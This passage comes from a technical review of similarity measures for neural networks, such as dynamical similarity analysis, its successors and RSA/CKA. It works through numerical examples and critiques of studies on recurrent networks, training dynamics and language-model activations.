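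But the two methods received different data. Ostrow and colleagues applied Procrustes distance to the average over trials and DSA to the individual noisy trials. The averages were practically identical by design, so no method that used them alone could have told the networks apart, and that includes DSA. The experiment therefore shows that the variation between trials contains information about the rule and that DSA can extract it. It does not show that shape metrics would fail if they could use the same variation. (This objection does not affect the deformed ring, where Procrustes distance was large because the shapes really did differ.)

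### Shape metrics that use the noise

Stochastic shape metrics, which compare the spread of responses as well as their average, offer a fairer comparison. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, applied them to noisy dynamics by treating each time point as a separate input. In two examples, the metrics could separate the effects of a network's recurrent connections from those of its external input, even though they don't explicitly model time.

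The one-unit networks show why this works. If both receive independent noise with a variance of 1 at every step, the variance over trials changes according to

P(t + 1) = a²P(t) + 1

The input b(t) does not appear in this equation, so adjusting it cannot hide the difference. Starting from zero, the counting network's variance rises to 1, 2 and then 3, because the network keeps all its past noise. The leaky network's variance rises to 1, 1.25 and then 1.31. The average trajectories are the same, but the squared stochastic shape distance, summed over the three steps, is 0.43.

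Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, showed that this method also fails to distinguish the networks if the noise is adjusted along with the input. In the one-unit case, giving the leaky network noise with variances of 1, 1.75 and 2.5 brings its variance across trials to 1, 2 and 3. Its mean and variance then match those of the counting network at every time point, so the stochastic shape distance is zero.

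The two networks still differ in how one moment relates to the next. The covariance between the states at steps 2 and 3 is a × P(2), which is 2 for the counting network and 1 for the leaky one. A trial that is high at step 2 is more likely to stay high if the network has a perfect memory. DSA can use this relation because it predicts each state from earlier ones. When Nejatbakhsh and colleagues adjusted both the inputs and the noise in the three decision models, DSA could still distinguish them, but only with well-chosen settings for the number of delays and the rank. With real recordings, researchers may have no known answer to guide that choice, but they can pick the settings that best predict the next state.

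Nejatbakhsh and colleagues propose another measure, causal optimal transport distance. For networks with normally distributed noise, both networks are driven with the same random shocks, after the shocks are rotated at each time step to make the trajectories match as closely as possible. The distance is how far apart the trajectories remain. A shock may affect only the present and the future. For the counting network and the adjusted leaky one, the distance is about 1.17.

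They compared the measures on a single unit in which they could change the rule and the noise separately.

| What changes between systems | Procrustes distance | Stochastic shape distance | DSA | Causal optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, with the same spread at each time point | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The noise level, with the same rule | No | Yes | No | Yes |

"Yes" means that the measure separated the systems. DSA's "no" is an advantage if the question is only whether two systems follow the same rule, but DSA misses a difference that could affect how reliably a network performs.

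A test on Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image step by step, had a less clear result. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues gave two versions of the model ten prompts, such as "bird" and "robot", and recorded 60 trajectories for each prompt in each of three repeats. Causal optimal transport and stochastic shape distance both put repeats of the same prompt closer together than different prompts, but DSA and Procrustes distance did not. The average trajectories contained almost no information about the prompt, since the images made from them were hard to tell apart. This explains why Procrustes distance failed, but not why DSA did, because DSA used the individual trajectories. DSA may have failed because the denoising process follows much the same rule for every prompt, and the prompt mainly affects where it ends up.

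Causal optimal transport also has drawbacks. It requires the covariance between every pair of units at every pair of times, which is a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix for 100 units recorded over 100 steps. It permits only rotations between the two state spaces, so it would treat the bent ring and the flat one as different systems. It therefore cannot replace DSA for comparing rules regardless of shape.

### Time during training

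So far, "time" has meant the steps of a recurrent network. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to training, where the state is the network's weights (or statistics computed from them) and the rule is the learning algorithm.

For example, in gradient descent on 3x² + 2y² with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.4 and y by 0.6. Two runs from different starting points take different paths but follow the same rule. With a learning rate of 0.05, the multipliers are 0.7 and 0.8, so the rule is different, although training still ends at the same minimum.

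Redman and colleagues used Koopman eigenvalues to compare the training of networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the difference between two sets of eigenvalues with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs the eigenvalues to minimise the total squared difference. In the gradient descent example, the best pairing matches 0.4 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.8. Averaging the squared differences and taking the square root gives about 0.25. The DSA distance between the two rules is 0.36, which is √2 times that value. Ostrow and colleagues prove that Redman and colleagues' measure is a special case of DSA.

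A match of this kind would mean that two training runs progress in an equivalent way, even if their weights never look alike. It would not show that the trained networks process their inputs by the same rule, because one learning algorithm can produce quite different networks from different data. Conversely, two algorithms can train differently and still produce the same network.

Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to training dynamics to identify the learning rule used to train a network. They used training records from Nayebi and colleagues, who had trained image networks with four rules, two standard forms of gradient descent and two designed to be more biologically plausible. For each rule, they drew 50 random groups of training records, each made up of 21 summary statistics of the weights and activations as they changed over training. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified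 the correct rule 88.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for Nayebi and colleagues' earlier linear classifier and 25% for guessing.

The accuracy fell to 81% when Ostrow and colleagues averaged over a wide range of DSA settings, and this figure is a better estimate of what other users could expect. Grouping the records may also have raised the accuracy, because it averages out differences between individual runs. Although they describe the approach as unsupervised, and the distances do not use the labels, the classifier that produced these percentages did.

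A second test used small three-layer networks trained with four learning rules, 50 networks per rule. Accuracy in identifying the rule was 89%, or 80% on average over different settings. Two of the rules were versions of feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through random weights. Ostrow and colleagues counted these two as one class because they clustered together, so always answering "feedback alignment" would have been right for half of the networks.

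### Depth as time

Depth is a third kind of time, with each layer counting as one step. This is the natural choice for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because its layers all have the same width and each adds to the output of the previous one. However, each layer has its own weights, so a single rule may not apply to all of them. Attractors also describe a system's long-run behavior, and it is not obvious what they mean for a transformer, which has only a few dozen layers.

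Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested how well one linear rule describes the changes between a transformer's layers. They used seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they ran 100 questions through a model and fitted a single matrix to the changes between all consecutive layers.

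In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers, the matrix predicted the next layer's activations with an average error of about 18%. It explained around 99% of the variance in the middle layers and none in the first step, where the model takes in the raw word embeddings. Successive layers of a transformer are very similar anyway, which makes the high figure for the middle layers less impressive. On five subjects, the matrix had an error of 19%, a little over a fifth lower than the 24.5% error from predicting no change.

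Kayal and Dashti then took the 50 strongest modes of each matrix, which are the directions along which the activations change, and compared subjects by the angles between their sets of modes. For 72% of subjects, the closest other subject was in the same broad category, such as humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split the questions in half and fitted each half separately, they could match a subject's two halves 97% of the time. College computer science, econometrics and computer security all had machine learning among their closest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may use a shared form of quantitative reasoning for these subjects, though overlapping vocabulary could produce a similar result.

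It is unclear how much these results depend on dynamics. Kayal and Dashti did not compare their method with a static description of each subject, such as its average activations, and they acknowledge that this might group the subjects equally well. All seven models were similar in how well their directions separate the subjects, but Kayal and Dashti did not test whether two models' activations change in the same way for the same subject. That would require aligning the models' fitted rules, as DSA does for recurrent networks.

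## Does dynamical similarity analysis detect equivalent dynamics?

DSA fits a linear rule to each network's activity, then looks for the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two rules. In an August 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues suggested that the distance remaining after alignment might show how far two systems are from being topologically equivalent, and hoped to prove this in later work. In the published version, they say that DSA does measure this. In support, they prove that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, but this does not imply that systems with the same eigenvalues are conjugate.

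Godara and colleagues argue that DSA can give a large distance between equivalent systems and a distance of zero between different ones.

### The argument from conjugacy

Suppose two systems with rules f and g are conjugate under a relabelling h, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

1. The relabelling also translates measurements. If v is a measurement of the second system, v(h(x)) is a measurement of the first.
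2. Because the systems are conjugate, we can translate a measurement before or after applying the Koopman operator, with the same result.
3. Choose a list of measurements for each system, Φ and Ψ. Write the two Koopman operators as matrices F and G, and the translation as the matrix P for which Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x). Step 2 then becomes PF = GP, or G = PFP⁻¹ if P has an inverse.
4. P has to come from a relabelling of states. DSA instead allows any rotation or reflection in its place.

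The first three steps are ordinary algebra, so the dispute is about whether rotations are a good substitute for P. Many rotations and reflections do not correspond to any relabelling. For example, suppose the measurements are the constant 1 and x, scaled to the same average size. Swapping them is a reflection, but no relabelling of the states can turn the constant into x, because a constant measurement stays constant under any relabelling.

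Many relabellings also fail to produce a rotation or reflection, because P is a rotation or reflection only if h preserves the weight each set of states has in the average. If all states on a line have equal weight, even h(x) = 2x does not preserve it, because it stretches every interval to twice its length.

### Equivalent systems far apart

Here is a small case in which rotations are not enough. Two linear systems have the matrices

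A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]]

The shear h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) makes them conjugate. For example, A takes (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.5). The shear turns these states into (2, 1) and (1.4, 0.5), and B takes the first to the second. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5.

However, A's eigenvectors are at right angles and B's are at 45 degrees, and a rotation can't change the angle between a matrix's eigenvectors. The squared entries of A sum to 1.06 and those of B to 1.22. The best rotation gives an overlap between the matrices of 1.093, so the squared distance is 1.06 + 1.22 − 2 × 1.093, or 0.094. The DSA distance is therefore about 0.31, although the systems are equivalent.

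DSA whitens the activations before fitting the matrices, so whether this happens in practice depends on which states the researcher records. If the states recorded from the second system are sheared copies of those from the first, whitening removes the shear and the distance is zero. But if the recorded states are uncorrelated and equally variable in both systems, whitening has no effect on the matrices and the distance between the same two rules stays at 0.31.

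Whitening cannot undo a nonlinear relabelling. In the previous section, we used cubing to show that a system that halves its state is conjugate to one that divides its state by eight. If we record the states directly, the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, which are 0.375 apart. Adding delays does not help, because each past value is a multiple of the current one.

Whether this is a mistake is debatable. A network that loses half its memory at each step is quite different from one that loses seven eighths, and a researcher studying memory would want to know about the difference, which conjugacy ignores. Godara and colleagues accept that other scientific aims may call for other notions of equivalence, but they object to treating a DSA distance as evidence about conjugacy.

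DSA can also tolerate a nonlinear relabelling, as it did when Ostrow and colleagues bent a ring attractor. But the bent and unbent activations came from the same simulation, so their states matched one to one. Steady motion round the ring also produces the same set of frequencies however the ring is bent. These conditions probably made the test easier than comparing two separately trained networks.

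### Different systems at distance zero

Godara and colleagues use Bernoulli shifts to illustrate the opposite failure. A state is a sequence of symbols, infinite in both directions, and the rule moves the sequence one place to the left. With two equally likely symbols, the sequence is a record of coin tosses, and with three, of rolls of a three-sided die.

For the coin, one measurement is the score of the symbol at position 0, which is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. A step later, the same measurement gives the score of the symbol that was at position 1, then the one at position 2, and so on. Repeatedly applying the Koopman operator therefore produces an endless chain of uncorrelated measurements. The product of the scores at several positions, such as 0 and 3, starts another chain. Every measurement with an average of zero is a combination of measurements from such chains.

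The die needs two separate scores for each position, so each pattern of positions starts more chains than it does for the coin. But both systems have infinitely many chains, which we can pair one to one. This pairing defines an infinite-dimensional rotation that turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other, a relation called unitary equivalence.

The two systems are nevertheless not conjugate. A sequence stays the same under the shift only if all its symbols are the same, so the coin has two fixed points and the die has three. More generally, 2ⁿ coin sequences repeat after n steps, compared with 3ⁿ die sequences. Conjugate systems also have the same entropy, the average amount of new information at each step, but the entropy is ln 2 (0.69) for the coin and ln 3 (1.10) for the die.

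This failure does not depend on having an infinite list of measurements. Suppose a researcher records each symbol as a single number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and uses two delays. The symbols are independent, so the best linear prediction of the next one is 0 for both systems. The two most recent values simply move down one place in the list. With enough data, both fitted matrices are

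[[0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

and the DSA distance is zero.

Coin tosses are an extreme case, since nothing about the next symbol is predictable. Many trained recurrent networks settle into fixed points or loops, which show up more clearly in a linear rule. Godara and colleagues cite work by Igor Mezić in which matching Koopman operators can sometimes imply conjugacy near a stable fixed point. But they also show that the two shifts remain non-conjugate when both are given the same extra component that halves at each step, so two systems that partly settle can still differ in a way that their Koopman operators do not reflect.

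### Two replies

Ostrow and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism by allowing a search over all invertible matrices when only conjugacy matters. This solves the problem with the shear, because the shear is an invertible matrix that turns A exactly into B.

It does not help with the other examples. For the systems that divide by two and by eight, C is a single number that cancels in CAC⁻¹, so the distance remains 0.375. For the coin and the die, a rotation already gives a perfect match, and allowing more alignments cannot increase the distance.

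Searching over invertible matrices also means the result is no longer a proper metric, because it depends on which system we transform. Let M = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] and N = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]]. Rescaling the coordinates can make the 1 in N as small as we like, so aligning N with M gives a distance of zero. M is the same in every coordinate system, so aligning M with N gives a distance of 1.

They also reply that the rotation-based distance is a proper metric, which is an advantage when clustering or classifying hundreds of networks. But it is a metric on the fitted matrices, and two systems that are not conjugate can have the same fitted matrix.

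*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to allow only rotations and reflections, which is that no other changes of coordinates preserve how strongly inputs can push a system in each direction. A researcher who cares about responses to input would therefore want the shear to count as a difference. This seems the better defence of DSA, but it requires giving up the claim that DSA tests for conjugacy.

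### Searching over relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which considers only alignments that come from a relabelling.

1. Choose a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is one or more adjustable numbers.
2. For each θ, find the matrix P that best predicts the second system's measurements at h_θ(x) from the first system's measurements at x, over a set of sample states.
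3. Compute ‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖, which is zero if P satisfies the equation that conjugacy requires.
4. Take the smallest value over all θ.

For the two matrices A and B, we could use the family h_θ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + θx₂, x₂). The score is then 0.4 × |1 − θ| / √(2 + θ²), which falls to zero at θ = 1, the true shear. If the family contained only the identity (θ = 0), the score would be 0.28 and we would miss the equivalence.

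They tested CSA on the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), which maps a number between 0 and 1 to another in that range. At k = 2 the system has a single stable fixed point, and at k = 4 it is chaotic. They took ten values of k between 2 and 4, fitted a Koopman matrix with 25 measurements to each system, and computed the distances between all pairs. Then they changed one side of each comparison without changing the underlying dynamics, and checked whether the pattern of distances stayed the same.

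In one test, they relabelled the states by x + θ sin(πx), with θ between 0 and 0.30. The correlation between the original and new DSA distances fell below 0.5 before θ reached its maximum, while CSA's stayed close to 1. The θ that CSA selected also followed the true value. In another test, they kept the states the same but measured them with sines and cosines on one side of the comparison and polynomials on the other.

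| Measure | Correlation with the original distances | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0.977 | 0.212 |
| DSA | 0.671 | 0.741 |

Godara and colleagues computed the error after fitting a straight line, so adding the same amount to every distance would not affect these scores. The scores therefore measure how well each method preserves the pattern of distances, but not whether equivalent systems are at distance zero.

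A third test measured that directly by comparing systems with copies relabelled by a wavy function. The systems move towards ½, and each step multiplies their distance from it by 0.5 or 0.8. With 100 delays, the CSA distance between a system and its copy never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the matrix's rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger.

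Godara and colleagues' version of DSA leaves out the whitening step in this test, but including it would probably not have removed the difference between the two systems. Two directions are enough to describe the original system, but its copy needs more, and these add eigenvalues such as 0.8³ that neither whitening nor an invertible alignment can remove.

In all these experiments, CSA searched a family that contained the true relabelling. Godara and colleagues did this deliberately to isolate the effect of the alignment, but it makes the comparison with DSA uneven. The systems that shrink by 0.5 and 0.8 are conjugate, through a relabelling similar to the cubing above. The wavy family does not include that relabelling, so CSA could not find this match.

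Nobody knows which family to use for two networks with hundreds of units. Godara and colleagues suggest flexible families, such as invertible neural networks, but did not test them. The delay-based version of CSA also uses each system's known rule to compute measurements at new states, which is not possible with brain recordings alone.

A CSA distance of zero also depends on the measurements. Suppose one system takes x to x/2, another takes x to −x/2, and the only measurement is x². This measurement shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step in both systems, so CSA gives a distance of zero with the identity as the relabelling. Yet the systems are not conjugate, because only the second changes the sign of the state at each step. CSA guarantees that its alignment comes from a relabelling, but not that the relabelling makes the systems equivalent.

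### Other successors to DSA

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) try to make DSA faster. Standard DSA has to restore the rotation constraint after every step of its search, which can take up most of the running time. Fast DSA has three alternative search methods. One allows small departures from a rotation but penalises them, and the other two are designed to search among rotations.

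Fast DSA also chooses the rank automatically. It estimates how large the singular values would be if the data were only noise, and discards any that are smaller. Behrad and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, projected into 128 recorded channels. With moderate noise, the method recovered the correct rank of three. When two networks have different estimated ranks, fast DSA uses the larger. It minimises the same distance as DSA, so the examples with the shear and the coin also apply to it.

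Generalized DSA addresses the choice of embedding. Delays are only one way to build a list of measurements, and Ostrow and colleagues note that other embeddings could replace them. A better list can fix some false negatives, but it is hard to know which measurements to include. In the halving example, adding the cube and the cube root fixes the false negative by making the eigenvalues match.

KoopSTD is designed for systems that change on several timescales at once, and it separates these timescales before comparing Koopman eigenvalues. Slow changes are easy to miss in a rule fitted from one step to the next. For example, memories that fade over about 1,000 and 2,000 steps have eigenvalues of roughly 0.9990 and 0.9995, which differ by only 0.0005.

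InputDSA adds the external input that DSA leaves out. It fits the rule x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the input and B describes how it enters the network. It then compares two networks by their B, AB, A²B and so on, the successive responses to a single pulse. In the previous section, a counting network and a leaky one followed the same path because their inputs differed. After a pulse of 1, the counting network's state over three steps is 1, 1, 1 and the leaky one's is 1, 0.5, 0.25, so the squared InputDSA distance over those steps is 0.81. Because InputDSA compares two sets of responses, the ordinary Procrustes solution gives the best rotation without a search.

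Huang and colleagues tested InputDSA on simulated networks of 20 units that combined two versions of A with two versions of B. They recorded only two units from each network, which makes B hard to estimate because an input can reach the unrecorded units first and affect the recorded ones later. They therefore used a fitting method that reconstructs the hidden state from past inputs and activations.

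They used the silhouette score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the distances separated the networks. In one set of simulations, InputDSA scored 0.94 for the two versions of A, compared with 0.6 for DSA. It scored 0.83 for the two versions of B, which DSA cannot compare. A simpler way of fitting the inputs scored only 0.19 for B, so much of the improvement came from the fitting method. InputDSA needs a record of the inputs or a good substitute, which is harder to obtain for a brain region than for an artificial network.

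DFORM (diffeomorphic vector field alignment), by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to searching for the relabelling itself. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as learning a nonlinear change of coordinates that aligns the two systems' vector fields, the arrows that show where each state moves next. DFORM looks for orbital equivalence, in which the paths match even if the systems move along them at different speeds. Because it learns the change of coordinates, it isn't limited to rotations, but a poor match could mean either that the dynamics differ or that the search failed.

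### Noisy and combined attractors

DSA could still be useful for ranking networks by similarity, even if it cannot establish conjugacy. Guilhot and colleagues tested this by comparing DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance in cases where they had reason to expect a particular ranking.

They began with sections of the Lorenz attractor. They added two different samples of noise to the same section and compared the results, halving the noise in stages. A measure that responds only to the underlying dynamics should stay constant. Over 1,400 comparisons, the dissimilarity changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. But DSA's small change is less impressive because its dissimilarity also remained furthest from zero, although the underlying attractor was identical.

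Guilhot and colleagues then added a second attractor to one side and gradually reduced both its size and the noise. They expected the dissimilarity to fall linearly, and a linear fit explained 99% of the variation for DSA, 97% for Procrustes distance and 96% for CKA. They describe DSA's advantage in these tests as very slight.

A larger difference appeared in trained recurrent networks. The main task combined simpler ones, such as remembering over a delay which of two signals was stronger, or choosing the weaker signal. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks solve such a task by combining the dynamics they use for its parts. Guilhot and colleagues therefore expected a network trained freely on the whole task to be most similar to networks pretrained on all the parts, less similar to those pretrained on some parts, and least similar to untrained ones.

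Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks for each training schedule and compared only networks with the same settings. DSA alone produced the expected order, separating networks that shared none, some or all of their training tasks, but it did not detect gradual differences among those that shared some. The researchers do not know why the other measures did worse. The expected order is a prediction from earlier work, so these tests do not establish that any two of the networks had equivalent dynamics.

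DSA distances were also larger between networks that differed more in accuracy, a relationship neither of the other measures showed. However, it was weak, and DSA distance accounted for only 12% of the variation.

The same experiment on Mamba, a state-space model, gave a different pattern. Most groups, including the untrained networks, were about equally similar to the freely trained ones. The exception, the group that could change only its input weights, was the least similar. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba may learn simple tasks mainly by changing how it reads out its hidden state, without changing that state's dynamics much. But Mamba's update rule depends on the input, and DSA has no separate term for input, so it may have missed some of what changed during training.

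## Does a similar representation mean a similar computation?

DSA tries to compare the rules that networks follow. More often, researchers compare static representations and infer from a high similarity score that the computations are also similar. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) discuss an example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Cichy and colleagues found that the dissimilarity matrices of image classifiers resembled those of the human visual cortex, and concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy results from the demands of categorising objects.

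Inferring a shared mechanism from a high similarity score requires assuming that the two systems would also match on other inputs, that they respond to the same input features, and that they use those features in the same way. Any of these assumptions can be false.

### Correlated features

Suppose one network responds only to the size of an object and another only to its brightness, each with a single unit. Four test images have sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each image's brightness equals its size. The six distances between pairs of images are then the same in both networks, so RSA and linear CKA are both 1 and the Procrustes distance is zero. If we use four images with the same sizes but brightnesses of 2, 4, 1 and 3, RSA falls to −0.8 and CKA to 0, although neither network has changed.

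Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of images a modulation effect. They demonstrated both with two systems whose formulas they knew. In one, the similarity between two inputs depended only on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other it depended only on the angle between them at the origin. The inputs were points in a plane that stood for birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. For birds and bicycles, points that were farther apart also happened to have larger angles between them, so the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. For dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation between the tables was low.

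They report that the same problems arise with brain recordings. They also argue that such confounds are likely in the usual image sets, because the categories are nested (animals and objects, then kinds of animal). Any feature that differs between animals and objects will produce much the same coarse pattern, so two systems can agree on that pattern while using different features. Cross-validation may not help, because the confound can be present in every part of the dataset. Researchers can correct for a confound statistically, but only if they have thought of it.

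The better test uses images in which the candidate features vary independently, like the second set above. This is practical for size and brightness but much harder for natural photographs, so a high score on one set of photographs is weak evidence about which features a network uses.

### One function, many hidden layers

Suppose we know that two networks compute exactly the same function. Their hidden layers can still differ, as Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show for networks that multiply the input by two matrices in turn:

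ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden layer is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the hidden layer becomes QW₁x.

The square and the rectangle from the first section can be the hidden layers of two such networks. Suppose the inputs are the corners of the square and the task is to reproduce them. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, the hidden layer is the square. If W₁ doubles the first coordinate and W₂ halves it, the hidden layer is the rectangle. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the RSA score between their hidden layers is only 0.65. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ have identical hidden layers even if their W₂ matrices perform different tasks.

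Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the solutions that reach the lowest possible training error. Many of these solutions barely constrain the geometry of the hidden layer. In a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, for example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. When they moved randomly through such solutions, RSA scores varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

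In two groups of solutions, the training data determine the hidden geometry up to a rotation or reflection. One group has the smallest weights overall, and the other has the smallest combination of hidden activations and output weights. RSA scores are stable within each group. Comparing a solution from one group with a solution from the other gives an imperfect score, even when both compute the same function.

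Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards a fixed geometry. Good performance on new data does not, because the best solutions for a second dataset still include ones with almost any geometry. Robustness to noisy inputs does not either, since the effect of input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. But robustness to noise in the weights does. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected error grows with

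‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H is the table of hidden activations. Large hidden activations amplify errors in the output weights, and large output weights amplify errors from the first layer. For the network with the square, the sum is 8 + 2 = 10, and for the one with the rectangle it is 20 + 1.25 = 21.25. The smallest possible sum is 8, which requires a square hidden layer with sides of about 1.41. Every network that is as robust as possible on this task therefore has a square hidden layer, in some orientation.

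Even then, the geometry does not quite determine the function. In Braun and colleagues' formula for these robust solutions, the hidden layer's table of inner products is the matrix square root of the same table for the outputs. The outputs of two robust networks with the same hidden geometry can therefore differ, but only by a rotation or reflection. For example, a network that labels dogs "cat" and cats "dog" would have the same hidden geometry as one that labels them correctly.

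Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units that don't feed into it. Several of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as in the linear case.

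Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an elephant-shaped geometry. Braun and colleagues trained the digit network from small initial weights, and its hidden geometry originally reflected the digit classes. Similarity scores may track function reasonably well for networks trained this way. But that depends on the training, and they say that robustness is a bias towards such solutions rather than a general principle.

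### How simple features dominate the score

Networks trained in the ordinary way also represent some features much more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one, a small network was trained to output two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every new input, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

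Similarity scores give more weight to features with more variance. Suppose two networks represent the same easy feature, and each also represents a hard feature with a tenth of the variance. If the two hard features are unrelated, linear CKA between the networks is 100/101, or about 0.99. Linear CKA between the first network and one that represents only the first network's hard feature is about 0.10.

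In the experiments, networks trained on both features looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks at all.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. It also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can divide the four possible cases along different boundaries. Each choice of boundaries discards different information, so two networks can give the same answers even when no linear map converts one network's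 hidden layer into the other's.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that the networks trained on both features do share a computation with those trained on the easy one, so the high score isn't wrong. But it doesn't cover everything the networks do.

They doubt that a new measure alone would solve this. Whitening the activations would make every direction count equally, but most directions are noise. In their simple network, only two directions affect the output. Changing the activations and watching the output is a stronger test of what a feature does, but researchers usually choose which features to change using the same variance-based tools, so they may never test the hard feature.

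### Before and after the "decision"

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) conclude that the large language models they studied share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning about it. They tested 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Across the 91 pairs formed by the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.875 in layers before the "decision" and 0.274 in layers after it.

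Much depends on where they place the decision. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They took the first layer at which the probe beat chance as the boundary between the two stages. But the probe predicts only whether the model will be right, so it could do fairly well by recognising which kind of problem the model tends to get wrong, long before the model has settled on an answer. The signal is also weak. A probe trained on one model and applied to another was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

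All the activations also come from the last input token, before the model has generated any output. "After the decision" therefore means later layers at that position, and the data don't include any reasoning the model might write out.

The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with Usama and Chang's separate analysis by depth, where they report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones. The two analyses may group the layers differently, but the drop after the decision should appear in both.

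Even if the drop is real, it wouldn't show that the models reason differently, just as a high score wouldn't show that they reason the same way. Braun and colleagues' networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers. Late layers also prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies may do that differently even if they have reached the same answer in the same way.

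The first of Usama and Chang's two further arguments is that the models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). But the difference was 0.110 in science, 0.084 in truthfulness, 0.007 in common sense and −0.122 in mathematics. The average of these is about 0.02, so much of the overall difference of 0.067 may arise because the hard and easy problems had different mixes of subjects.

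The other is that removing the directions that predict success changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They take this to mean that the models share information about correctness without using it. However, a model need not use a signal that a problem is difficult to solve that problem, so there was little reason to expect the answers to change.

Their comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones had 0.612. A CKA of 0.8 between two trained language models is therefore not evidence on its own that they learned the same thing.

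### Testing the measures against behaviour

Validating a similarity measure requires pairs of networks whose similarity is known in some other way. The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, partly relies on the networks' behaviour. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Each combination has ten networks that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. In one test, a measure scores well if the pairs it ranks as most different also differ most in accuracy. Another test compares the networks' outputs on individual inputs instead of their accuracy.

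Khandait and Gerken ran their diffusion-based measures on ReSi alongside 24 others. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and an uninformative measure would average 0. BERT and SmolLM2 are language models, and VGG11 and VGG19 are image classifiers. The measures in the last two rows combine several layers by alternating diffusion. Distance correlation is similar to CKA but uses distances instead of inner products.

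| Measure | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | VGG11, accuracy | VGG19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Angular shape distance | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Representation topology divergence | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Alternating diffusion with CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
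| Alternating diffusion with distance correlation | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The diffusion-based measures scored best in each of these columns, but not in all the others. For BERT's outputs, a measure that compares the ranking of nearest neighbours scored 0.56, compared with 0.40 for alternating diffusion with CKA. For two ResNet image classifiers, the best measure was CKA after several steps of the random walk, which scored 0.38 and 0.18, compared with 0.36 and 0.16 for ordinary CKA.

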